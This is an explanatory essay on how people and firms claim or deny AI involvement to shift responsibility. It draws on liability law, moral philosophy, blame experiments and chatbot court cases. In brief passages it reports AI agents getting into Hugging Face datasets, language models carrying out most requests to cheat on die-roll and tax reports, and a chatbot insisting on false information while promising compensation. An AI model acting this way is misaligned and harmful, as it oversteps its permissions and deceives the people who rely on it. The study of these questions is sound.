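# Claiming and Denying AI Involvement to Shift Responsibility

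## What is gained by claiming or denying that an AI was involved?

People and organisations now leave much of their decision-making, drafting and customer service to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. When the result does harm or earns money, someone usually wants to know whether a person or an AI produced it. The answer can affect who takes the blame, who pays and who gets the credit, and the party best placed to give it tends to have a stake in it. Claiming AI involvement means saying that an AI did something, or overstating how much it did. Denying AI involvement means saying that an AI did not do something, or hiding or understating what it did. Either kind of statement may be true or false.

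In one invented case, a lettings firm rejects a tenant's application because a manager disliked her. When she complains, the firm avoids responsibility for the decision by replying that its AI screening software gave her a low score and that nobody on the staff could have changed the result. In a second invented case, a consultant charges a client for three weeks' work on a forty-page market report, though AI software wrote nearly all of it in an afternoon. When the client asks, the consultant says that he wrote it himself so that he can keep the fee.

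The table sets what happened against what someone said about it.

| What happened | Someone says an AI did it | Someone says a person did it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI did it | True claim | False denial (the consultant) |
| A person did it | False claim (the lettings firm) | True denial |

A misreport is a false claim or a false denial that an AI was involved. A true report can be just as convenient for the speaker, but being true does not make it an excuse. Even if the software really had rejected the tenant, the firm would still have chosen to use it, set the pass mark and acted on the score.

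Often a person and an AI system both contributed, and the false report misstates how much each did. The manager may have glanced at a score before acting on his dislike, and the consultant may admit to using software "for editing". A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth involves a similar dispute. Killoran and Park (2026) recount in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that families of deceased patients allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew of a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the tool was only a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. Neither account is a court finding, and the case was still ongoing in April 2026.

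### What a report can change

A deployer is the person or organisation that uses an AI system, not the developer who built it. By claiming AI involvement, a deployer may hope to shift a loss onto the developer or leave nobody responsible for it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI harms, describes some companies that point to another firm in the chain and others that portray the AI as accountable for its own output, as Air Canada did with its chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*.

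How independently an AI system worked can affect who is liable for the harm it causes. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by an industry-led panel of lawyers, sets out how existing English law applies to unintended harm. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, a law firm's report on the statement, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely a court is to hold its developer liable for what it does without that input. This gives the deployer a reason to describe the system as self-directing and the developer a reason to describe it as a tool the deployer controls.

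Moral blame is separate from legal liability, since a company can win in court and still lose its customers. The risk of professional discipline can also give people a reason to claim or deny that AI was involved. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, mentions numerous lawyers who used AI for research and then cited authorities that do not exist. Such a lawyer might name the tool, so that an invented case looks like carelessness rather than fraud, or might hide it, because relying on it unchecked was the breach. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the Taskforce thinks professionals may also be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it.

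People often gain by denying that an AI was involved when credit, ownership or price is at stake. A scientist who hides an AI's contribution gets credit for all of the work. In the United States, copyright protects only human authorship, so an illustrator who hides the use of AI may keep a right that they would lose by disclosing it. But some buyers and investors pay more for AI, so a start-up whose staff do the work by hand can profit by claiming that software does it. Someone embarrassed by a genuine recording may also gain by claiming that AI made it, a benefit that scholars call the liar's dividend.

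A party may also want to give opposite reports to different audiences. The lettings firm could tell the tenant that the software decided, and tell a regulator who insists on human review that the manager did. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of accidents with automated machines, Elish (2019) finds something similar in the public statements about Tesla's steering software. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2015 that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel but could not give up responsibility. Elish observes that statements elsewhere emphasized the car's autonomy.

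*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), a critique of the industry's vocabulary, makes a related charge about an incident in July 2026, when agents developed by OpenAI got into datasets on Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. It argues that talk of "rogue" and "autonomous" agents recast OpenAI's security failures as unpredictable quirks, while the loose term "AI" draws investors to systems that do not yet exist. The agents may well have acted without being told to, but the paper objects that this explanation took the place of an account of OpenAI's own precautions.

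### Fault, cause and foresight

The legal effect of reporting AI involvement depends on a few ordinary concepts. Fault is a failure to take required care, or a wrongful intention, that helps make a party answerable for harm. Negligence is fault through carelessness. Whittaker, a member of the Taskforce's expert group, lists the elements of negligence in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary of the Taskforce's statement: a person owed someone a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and by doing so caused foreseeable harm.

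Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it on producers, who must pay for injuries caused by their defective products however careful they were. Whittaker explains that the Act currently covers AI only inside physical goods such as robots, and that pure software probably falls outside it.

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for the wrong of another who acts for it, as an employer does for an employee. Because an AI is not a legal person, nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, though an employer can be liable for a worker who misuses one. This gives the lettings firm a motive to blame the software. If the manager wronged the tenant, the firm is automatically liable. If the software did it, she may have to show that the firm itself was careless in choosing or running the software. *Blaming the Machine, Billing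 the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, suggests removing this advantage by holding firms to the same vicarious standard for AI agents as for staff. In England, the advantage is already limited for false statements, because a business that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation when the chatbot misinforms a customer.

To decide causation, a court first asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and then whether harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable. A defendant can also argue that an unconnected event, called an intervening cause, broke the chain of causation. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that passes an enormous number of tests and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can establish. Its makers could argue that no one could have foreseen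 this. The Commission answers that even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and that the exact mechanism need not be. But makers who took every reasonable precaution may not have breached any duty, in which case perhaps no one is liable. The Commission adds that the law also leaves plenty of harm without a liable party when no AI is involved.

Some offences also require a state of mind, so claiming that an AI wrote a statement could greatly help a defendant. English law, for example, makes it a crime to mislead investors knowingly or recklessly. The Commission imagines a company whose AI handles all its messages to investors, without anyone checking them, and learns that false statements bring in more money. If an executive had written the messages, prosecutors could look for proof of what the executive knew. If the AI wrote them, prosecutors may have to show that the company was aware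 of the risk of false statements and took it unreasonably, which is harder if the AI's behaviour was unexpected. A company could therefore escape conviction by falsely claiming that an AI wrote an executive's letters.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can be held responsible for some harm done by sufficiently independent machines. On this view, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts, deciding freely and having real alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating instructions set out what the user controls and what the maker controls. For example, the user is responsible if a candle in normal use burns down a house, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

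A machine that keeps learning while in use disrupts the division. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which leads to a large financial loss. The lift has changed its own settings since its makers installed it, and they could not have predicted what it would do. They also could not have removed such errors beforehand, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to fairly take responsibility for them, and he called these cases the responsibility gap.

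Critics reply that somebody decided to use the machine. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to a commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. The commander chose to activate the weapon, knowing that it would then act on its own and might err, and so had both control and foresight when making that choice. The case against a business that deploys AI is even stronger. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, points out that such a company typically controls the AI's goals, guardrails and monitoring, as well as the procedure for calling in a human. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the lift's makers might be responsible for selling it without proper warning of the dangers, but he set this aside as a separate point, while his critics consider it the main one.

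Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and finds many people responsible where Matthias found none. A lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck still owes the parents an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that he had a duty to guard against. By the same reasoning, the engineers, testers and users of a self-driving lorry may all have to answer for what it does. Kiener uses "answer" to mean explaining oneself and acknowledging one's part, which a person who took due care can do without being blamed or having to pay compensation.

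The gap also differs from uncertainty about who is responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after failures by several people. It was hard to determine how much responsibility each person bore, but some people were responsible. The worry about a gap is stronger where AI agents act with no evident operator. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility may then become too diffuse to have any practical effect. A firm that bought, configured and profited from its software is in a very different position.

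Elish describes a different failure, the "moral crumple zone", in which a nearby human takes the blame for a system that he or she hardly controlled. The human absorbs blame much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, except that here the human protects the machine. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators had indeed shut off pumps they should have left running, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had tolerated a faulty filter for weeks.

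In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators said in a preliminary report that the software had failed to recognise her and that the car's built-in emergency braking did not work in autonomous mode. The local police chief nevertheless suspected early on that Uber would not be at fault, and raised the possibility of charges against the safety driver, who had been looking down. A company might understate its system's part in an accident because a verdict of human error leaves the product's reputation intact. Elish does not say, however, that such operators did nothing wrong, or that companies always plan for them to be blamed. Some organisations name a responsible person before anything goes wrong but give that person no authority to intervene. *No One to Blame* (2026) calls this nominal responsibility.

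### When a misreport pays

Let G be what a party gains from the false report compared with the true one, q the chance that someone exposes the lie, and S the added penalty on exposure: the fine, dismissal or lost custom over and above what honesty would have cost. A party who cares only about the average outcome does better by lying when

G > q × S

Suppose the lettings firm saves 10,000 (G) by falsely blaming its software, but faces a penalty of 50,000 (S) if the lie is exposed. With a one in ten chance of exposure (q = 0.1), the expected penalty is 5,000, so the firm gains 5,000 on average by lying. With q = 0.3, the expected penalty is 15,000, so the firm loses 5,000 on average. It breaks even at q = 0.2, which is G divided by S.

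This version assumes that the firm keeps its 10,000 even if it is exposed. If it must also return the money, lying pays only when (1 − q) × G > q × S. The chance of exposure at which lying stops paying then falls from one in five to one in six, so lying still pays at q = 0.1.

Heavier penalties can make up for a low chance of exposure, q, but only up to a point. If q is one in fifty, the penalty S must exceed 500,000 to deter a lie worth 10,000, and few courts would fine a letting agent that much over one tenant. A rule could instead reduce G, the gain from the lie. If the firm owed the tenant the same compensation whether a manager or a program rejected her, the false claim would not reduce what it owed, whatever the value of q, though it might still spare the firm some embarrassment.

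q is likely to be low because involvement is a matter of degree, so many misreports contain some truth. In 2015 Tesla proposed that its car should change lanes by itself only after the driver approved the change with the turn signal. A speaker could then say that the car changed lanes or that the driver did, and picking the convenient answer would not plainly be a lie. Penalties for lying often require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false, and this vagueness makes that hard to prove.

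The party whose account is in doubt usually holds the records that could settle the matter, such as logs, prompts and drafts. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay cannot see how long a reviewer spent on the file, or whether the reviewer was free to depart from the software's estimate. Even full access may not be enough, because developers often cannot tell why a model produced a particular output. Finished work also rarely shows its origin. The consultant's client has forty pages of competent prose that a person or an AI could have written, and the tenant's rejection letter would read the same whether a person or software had turned her down.

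## Do people blame a person less when an AI is involved?

A lettings firm that blames its software for a manager's decision gains little unless people then judge the firm less harshly. Psychologists and economists have tested whether this happens, and their results conflict. In some experiments, people who handed a task to a machine were treated more leniently when the task went wrong, or felt less responsible for the outcome. In others, participants held a person more responsible for a mistake when that person's teammate was an AI than when the teammate was human.

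### Handing a task to a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) used money to measure blame. In a laboratory at a German university, 149 people each had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. The delegate was another participant for about half of them, and for the rest it was an algorithm set to make as many mistakes as the participants did. A computer drew one of the ten answers at random, and a third participant received extra money only if that answer was right.

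The third participant could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units, worth four euros. They chose an amount for each possible case without knowing which had occurred. After a failure, they gave an average of 8.53 units to someone who had relied on their own work and 12.96 to someone who had relied on the algorithm. When the delegate was a human, the averages were 7.29 for relying on one's own work and 8.26 for delegating, a difference that could easily be chance. After a success, delegating made no reliable difference, whether to a human or to the algorithm.

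Using the algorithm was therefore worth about 44 cents when things went wrong. Most of the "punishment" was a smaller reward, since the averages stayed above zero. The evidence is fairly weak. A gap as large as the one for the algorithm would occur by chance about 4% of the time, just inside the usual 5% limit, and the researchers tested the two groups separately instead of testing whether one gap was larger than the other. Participants did not seem to exploit the effect, since 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to a human, not a statistically significant difference. They mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

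The algorithm in that experiment made an honest mistake, but people may be less forgiving when a machine treats someone unfairly for its user's benefit. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged unfair splits of money even less socially appropriate when they came from a machine acting for a person than when they came from a human. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found neither leniency nor a penalty for delegating to a language model in economic games. Participants behaved about as generously when the other player had delegated decisions to the model as when the model took over at random, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 respectively on an index of prosocial behaviour.

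### What delegators feel and do

People may also hand decisions over to ease their own conscience, whatever others think. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between donating $5 for a mosquito net for one child and donating $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The choice did not affect participants' own pay, and they could leave it to a delegate. Among 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was another participant. In a second study of more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

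To test whether people were trying to shed responsibility, Hüholt and Szech made the donation hypothetical for some of the second group. Participants delegated to the AI more often when the money was real (29.7%) than when it was hypothetical (25.9%), but delegated to a human less often (15.9% against 20.7%). Participants with an AI delegate also rated AI as better at such decisions when the money was real (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale), while those with a human delegate rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people convince themselves to trust the AI because they want to hand over the choice.

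The participants' explanations fit this account less well. In the first study, only 19% of those who delegated to the AI mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who delegated to a human. Of those who delegated to the AI, 44% said that it would decide better, but people could say this whether they had talked themselves into trusting the AI or simply thought it was good at comparing charities. In the second study, people who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially those who delegated to an AI, but people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

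Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, tested whether involving an AI makes people more selfish. They gave participants $10 to divide with another person. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code, although this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so, and they gave away significantly less money. A control condition replaced ChatGPT with an ordinary program that followed the same steps, to separate the effect of a seemingly responsible agent from that of mere distance. Generous people were more likely to choose the AI, which suggests that the drop in giving was not due to greedy people choosing it.

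How a person instructs a machine can also affect how honest they are. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments, most of them using a well-known test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results, earning one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six, so they could earn more by exaggerating. When they made the reports themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write down what a machine should report for each possible roll, and about half were when they picked example data to train the machine. When they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% asked for honest reports.

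Someone who sets the dial to profit can later truthfully say that they never told the machine to lie. But the vagueness of the instruction seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans. In a similar experiment about tax, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%. However, the machines, language models that are now out of date, carried out about 95% of the requests to cheat fully on the die rolls and 60% of those on tax, while human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%. Nobody judged the participants afterwards, so the results are about the temptation to cheat, not the chance of escaping blame.

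### Giving the machine a mind

In 2020, Stanford's medical centre gave only seven of its more than 1,300 resident physicians a dose in its first round of Covid vaccinations. Its leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo used this and similar incidents to test whether people blame an AI more, and the humans around it less, when the AI seems to have a mind.

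In the first study, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility for each incident among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point they gave the AI on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind it had, they assigned it about four percentage points more responsibility and the company about three fewer. These were only correlations, so Joo next varied how human the AI seemed. Some of the 163 people in the second study read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. This time participants rated each party separately, with no fixed total. They blamed the humanlike AI more than the plain one but did not blame the company any less.

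The third study had 101 participants and went back to asking them to divide 100% of the blame. They again gave more of it to a humanlike AI, this time one named Tony that played the guitar, and less to the company. Both effects were small and were statistically significant only because Joo tested just for changes in the predicted direction.

The company's share therefore fell only when the blame had to add up to 100%. Under that rule, any extra blame for the AI must come from someone else's share, so participants may not have thought the company any less blameworthy. Even under that rule, they blamed the company more than the AI. But the fixed total is realistic, since American juries often have to divide fault in the same way.

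### Sharing a task with an AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that when a human and an AI work as a team, people shift responsibility towards the human. In four studies, a total of 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. The team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't indicate which member was at fault. In one version both members were human, and in the other a human worked with an AI. Participants then used a slider to divide responsibility between the two members.

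In all four studies, participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the other team member was an AI. The difference ranged from 7 to about 14 points out of 100, or 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, which is small to fairly large. The effect appeared whether the mistake was serious or trivial, and even when participants imagined that they were the human on the team, although people usually try to protect themselves. In the first study, participants took 47.8 points of responsibility when they worked with an AI and 40.8 when they worked with a colleague. They still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

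Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People think of an AI as bound by its instructions, so they assume that the human had the real choice. In the second study, this perception statistically accounted for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point difference. Participants' views of how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect. The results would be more convincing if the researchers had registered their predictions in advance. All four studies also used the same kind of workplace.

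### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in that Feier and colleagues compared people who used a machine with people who did the work alone, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. Someone who made the mistake alone would presumably have carried all the responsibility, so involving an AI could reduce a person's blame, but by less than involving a colleague would. This cannot be the whole explanation, because delegating to a human in the puzzle experiment should then have protected people from blame better than delegating to the algorithm did, but it gave no reliable protection.

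The human's control over the outcome may explain more. Someone who delegated the puzzles could not check the answers, whereas a loan officer on a team with an AI could presumably have questioned its recommendation. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 911 people that support this. Participants used an AI app to decide whether mushrooms were edible, then read about someone who was poisoned after the app made a mistake. They blamed each party according to its duty and ability to prevent the poisoning. On this account, a deployer who says "the AI did it" will avoid little blame if the audience knows the deployer could have stopped it.

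The effect of real stakes is less clear. The puzzle experiment used real money and the loan studies used stories, which could explain why their results differ. But Hüholt and Szech also mention a study by Kirchkamp and Strobel in which people shared decisions in a money-dividing game. Kirchkamp and Strobel found no significant difference in felt responsibility between all-human teams and teams with a machine. Nobody has yet run the same task as both delegation and teamwork, with and without real money, which would answer the question more directly.

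The result also depends on whom participants can blame. The slider in the loan studies ran only between the human and the teammate, so participants could not blame the bank. The studies therefore cannot show whether a company escapes blame by using AI, but they do suggest that its employee may end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

People may also accept an excuse more readily when it is their own. Hüholt and Szech describe a study by Dong and Bocian in which people assigned more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for someone else's. Similarly, when the other team member in the loan studies was an AI, participants gave 64 points of responsibility to an employee called Jo but only 56 to themselves in the same position. A manager who sincerely believes the software was at fault could therefore overestimate how readily other people will accept that explanation.

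In all of these experiments, participants learned about the AI from the researchers, not from someone who stood to gain by blaming it. The results may therefore overstate how much blaming an AI protects a deployer, because a real audience can doubt whether the deployer is telling the truth.

### Mock jurors and blame leakage

The law cannot find an AI at fault, which creates a further problem for jurors who blame one. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, the mock-juror study mentioned earlier, examined what happens to the AI's share of the blame when jurors can no longer assign it to the AI.

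The researchers recruited 199 American adults online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and taught them a simple version of legal fault, as carelessness that causes foreseeable harm. Each participant then judged two of four stories in which a victim lost $100,000:

- A fan clones an influencer's voice and shares the recordings online. A scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
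- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet plan, ignores its warning to see a doctor, and also fasts on a friend's advice.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
- A restaurant owner asks an AI to speed up his website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

In these stories, the deployer is the company that built and ran the AI, and the user is the person who gave it instructions. In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. About 36% gave the AI a share in at least one of their two stories. Participants blamed the AI more often for the leaked novel and the deleted records, where the company's product had helped cause the loss, than for the kidnapping scam and the diet. Unlike Joo, the researchers found at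 most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing a mind in it, but they asked whether participants saw minds in the AI systems they used in daily life, not in the ones in the stories.

In the second phase, the researchers explained that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked participants to divide the fault again among the other three. They used two measures of blame leakage, which occurs when the AI's share moves to the user or the victim instead of the deployer.

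The first measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's entire share. By this standard, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 allocations that had blamed the AI, or 73%. The second assumes that everyone's share should grow in proportion once the AI is gone, which is how American courts commonly reallocate the share of a defendant who cannot pay. By this standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 allocations, or 27%. (The researchers left out two allocations that had put all of the fault on the AI, since there was nothing to scale up.)

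The 73% figure depends on a moral view about deployers that the researchers use as an illustration but don't fully endorse. The 27% figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame onto the user or the victim. But it may partly reflect people changing their minds, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI listed both times. Participants also decided without hearing from lawyers or deliberating with other jurors.

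### What leakage costs a victim

How much a victim loses through leakage depends on two sets of legal rules, one of which deals with the victim's own fault. Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so a victim who is 30% at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $70,000. Under contributory negligence, a victim with any fault recovers nothing. The study also tested a compromise that bars recovery only for victims who are at least 50% at fault.

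The other set of rules covers cases with several defendants. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for their own share of the fault, even if another has no money. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is at fault. A modified version of this rule applies only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault.

In a hypothetical case, a freelance bookkeeper tells an accounting company's AI agent to pay a shop's bills, and the agent sends $100,000 to a fraudster. The shop's owner had ignored a warning from her bank. A juror first assigns 10% of the fault to the owner, 25% to the company, 15% to the bookkeeper and 50% to the AI, then learns that the AI cannot bear any fault. The table shows three ways to reassign the AI's 50%, and what the owner recovers under comparative negligence if the bookkeeper has no money.

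| What happens to the AI's 50% | Owner's fault | Company's fault | Bookkeeper's fault | Owner recovers under proportionate liability | Owner recovers under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company takes all of it | 10% | 75% | 15% | $75,000 | $90,000 |
| Everyone's share doubles | 20% | 50% | 30% | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| More goes to the owner and bookkeeper | 30% | 35% | 35% | $35,000 | $70,000 |

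The facts are the same in every row, but under proportionate liability the owner could receive anything from $35,000 to $75,000. The modified rule with the 51% threshold makes the difference larger. If the company takes all of the AI's share, it passes the threshold and owes the full $90,000. If everyone's share doubles, it falls just short and owes only $50,000. Under contributory negligence the owner gets nothing in any row, because she was partly at fault from the start. A blameless victim would lose the whole award under that rule if a single percentage point of blame shifted to them.

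A ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously, such as California's AB 316, would not by itself prevent leakage, because leakage begins only after the AI is off the list.

### Do jurors adjust the facts to suit the rule?

Some of these rules have what the researchers call a liability cliff, a percentage of fault at which the money owed jumps. A sympathetic juror might be tempted to change the finding of fault to get the victim paid. Under joint and several liability, for example, the juror could assign 1% of the fault to a blameless company because the person at fault can't pay.

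The third phase tested this. The researchers taught a randomly chosen group about comparative negligence and proportionate liability, which have no cliff, and taught everyone else one rule with a cliff. Participants then divided the fault again while a live calculator showed what each party would owe.

Few allocations crossed a cliff, a percentage at which the finding changes sides. Among participants who had learned about a cliff, 10 of 258 allocations crossed it, and nine of those changes helped the victim. In the comparison group, where participants didn't know that these percentages mattered, 3 of 131 allocations crossed them. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they raised the share of findings that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6.

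Participants who did cross the threshold tended to give new reasons without mentioning the money. One raised the company's fault for the leaked novel from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, though the story contained no such assurance. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the bar on compensation, but gave almost the same explanation as before.

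The test was stronger for some rules than for others. A participant would be tempted only if their allocation started near the cliff and on the side that hurt the victim. Only 23% of allocations met that condition under contributory negligence, so finding no effect there is only weak evidence that none exists. Under joint and several liability, 88% met it, and the estimated effect was just 0.6 percentage points, though the margin of error allows for an effect of up to 7.5 points.

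### The proposed reform

The researchers propose that American legislators apply joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an unintended harm that cannot be divided. The victim could then collect the full award from a company able to pay it, even if jurors had shifted much of the AI's blame onto a user who had no money. In the invented case, if everyone's share doubles, the owner would receive $80,000 under the reform instead of $50,000.

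The researchers' proposal would not restore what the owner loses when the AI's blame moves onto her. Her own fault rises from 10% to 20% in that row, which costs her $10,000 under either rule. In 23 of the 97 allocations that had blamed the AI, the blame moved only to the victim, and the researchers acknowledge that their proposal would not help there. The proposal also depends on jurors finding the company at least partly at fault. One participant put 65% of the fault for the deleted records on the AI and saw no reason to blame the company separately. If a jury took that view and still assigned the company no fault after the AI came off the list, the victim could not collect from the company.

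Such an exception has precedents. Nevada and Oregon generally use proportionate liability for negligence but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, which covers software, businesses liable for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable.

The main objection is that a company could pay far more than its share of the fault. If the accounting company were 5% to blame and the bookkeeper had no money, the company could owe the owner's entire award. The researchers accept that this might slow innovation by smaller firms, but argue that the added incentive to prevent harm and insure against it outweighs this drawback.

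## Can an organisation escape liability by saying the AI did it?

Since an AI cannot be liable, a company that blames one in court still has to explain why it should not pay. It has four main arguments: that the AI was a distinct actor, that nobody could have foreseen its output, that the user misused it or should have checked the answer, and that a disclaimer had warned the user. Courts have so far given little support to the first. Some companies have won anyway, usually because the person suing could not show carelessness or a loss.

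### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada did not give the discount after travel. The reply linked to a page with the correct rule.

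Moffatt booked flights there and back at full price, for about 795 and 845 Canadian dollars, and applied for the discount within a week. An employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it afterwards. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative admitted that it contained "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The two sides could not agree on a refund, and Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes.

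The tribunal member who heard the case, Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. He found that Moffatt had proved each of them:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The chatbot's statement was inaccurate or misleading.
- Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
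- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- Moffatt lost money by relying on it, since someone who expected to pay the full fare would not have flown at the last minute.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have excused it for mistakes by its human staff. Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is therefore his description of what the argument implied. Commentators often attribute the idea to the airline, as Sookman (2024) does in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a lawyer's note on the case.

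Rivers rejected the argument in a few lines. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have followed the link, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. The airline tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so that defence failed. The airline also did not argue that the error was unforeseeable. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

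The *Moffatt* decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind other courts. Daly, Allan and Low (2024) discussed it by email with fellow legal scholar Steve Hedley in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Hedley thought its analysis was rather superficial, and Daly noted that an employee had represented the airline because the tribunal generally does not allow lawyers. Low thought the result was plainly right, though, because a business can use any technology it likes to make statements but should expect to be liable if they mislead people.

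The principle is also much older than chatbots. Sookman describes an American case in which an insurer had to honour a policy that its computer had renewed. Courts in such cases often reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers direct, which is a poor description of a modern language model. Rivers instead relied on whose website it was, which does not change as the software becomes more independent.

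The chatbot may not have been AI in the current sense. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, in National Magazine, quotes an Air Canada spokesperson as saying that the company developed it before generative AI was available. The tribunal heard nothing about how the chatbot worked. Sookman suggests that the airline could have defended itself by explaining how it trained and tested the chatbot, which might have shown that it took care even though the answer was wrong. With more money at stake, it might also have brought an outside developer into the case. The lawyers National Magazine interviewed said that Canadian courts had not yet decided whether an AI developer owes anything to a customer who never bought its product.

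### A promise that bound nobody

A Chinese court later heard a case about a chatbot that promised compensation for its own mistakes. In 2025 a user asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions. The app gave wrong information about a campus and maintained that it was correct when he pointed out the error. It also said he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the app's provider there for 9,999 yuan.

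The court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an account by two lawyers, dates the ruling to December 2025, while Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* dates it to January 2026. Neither side appealed. The lawyers worked from the court's announcement because the judgment was not public.

According to CTILS, the court held that the AI's promise of compensation bound neither the AI, which is not a legal person, nor the provider, which had made no promise itself. The court reasoned that the app was not the provider's agent, representative or messenger, and that there was no evidence the provider had set it up to offer compensation. It added that the user could not reasonably take the offer as a commitment from the provider, because such systems are known to be unreliable.

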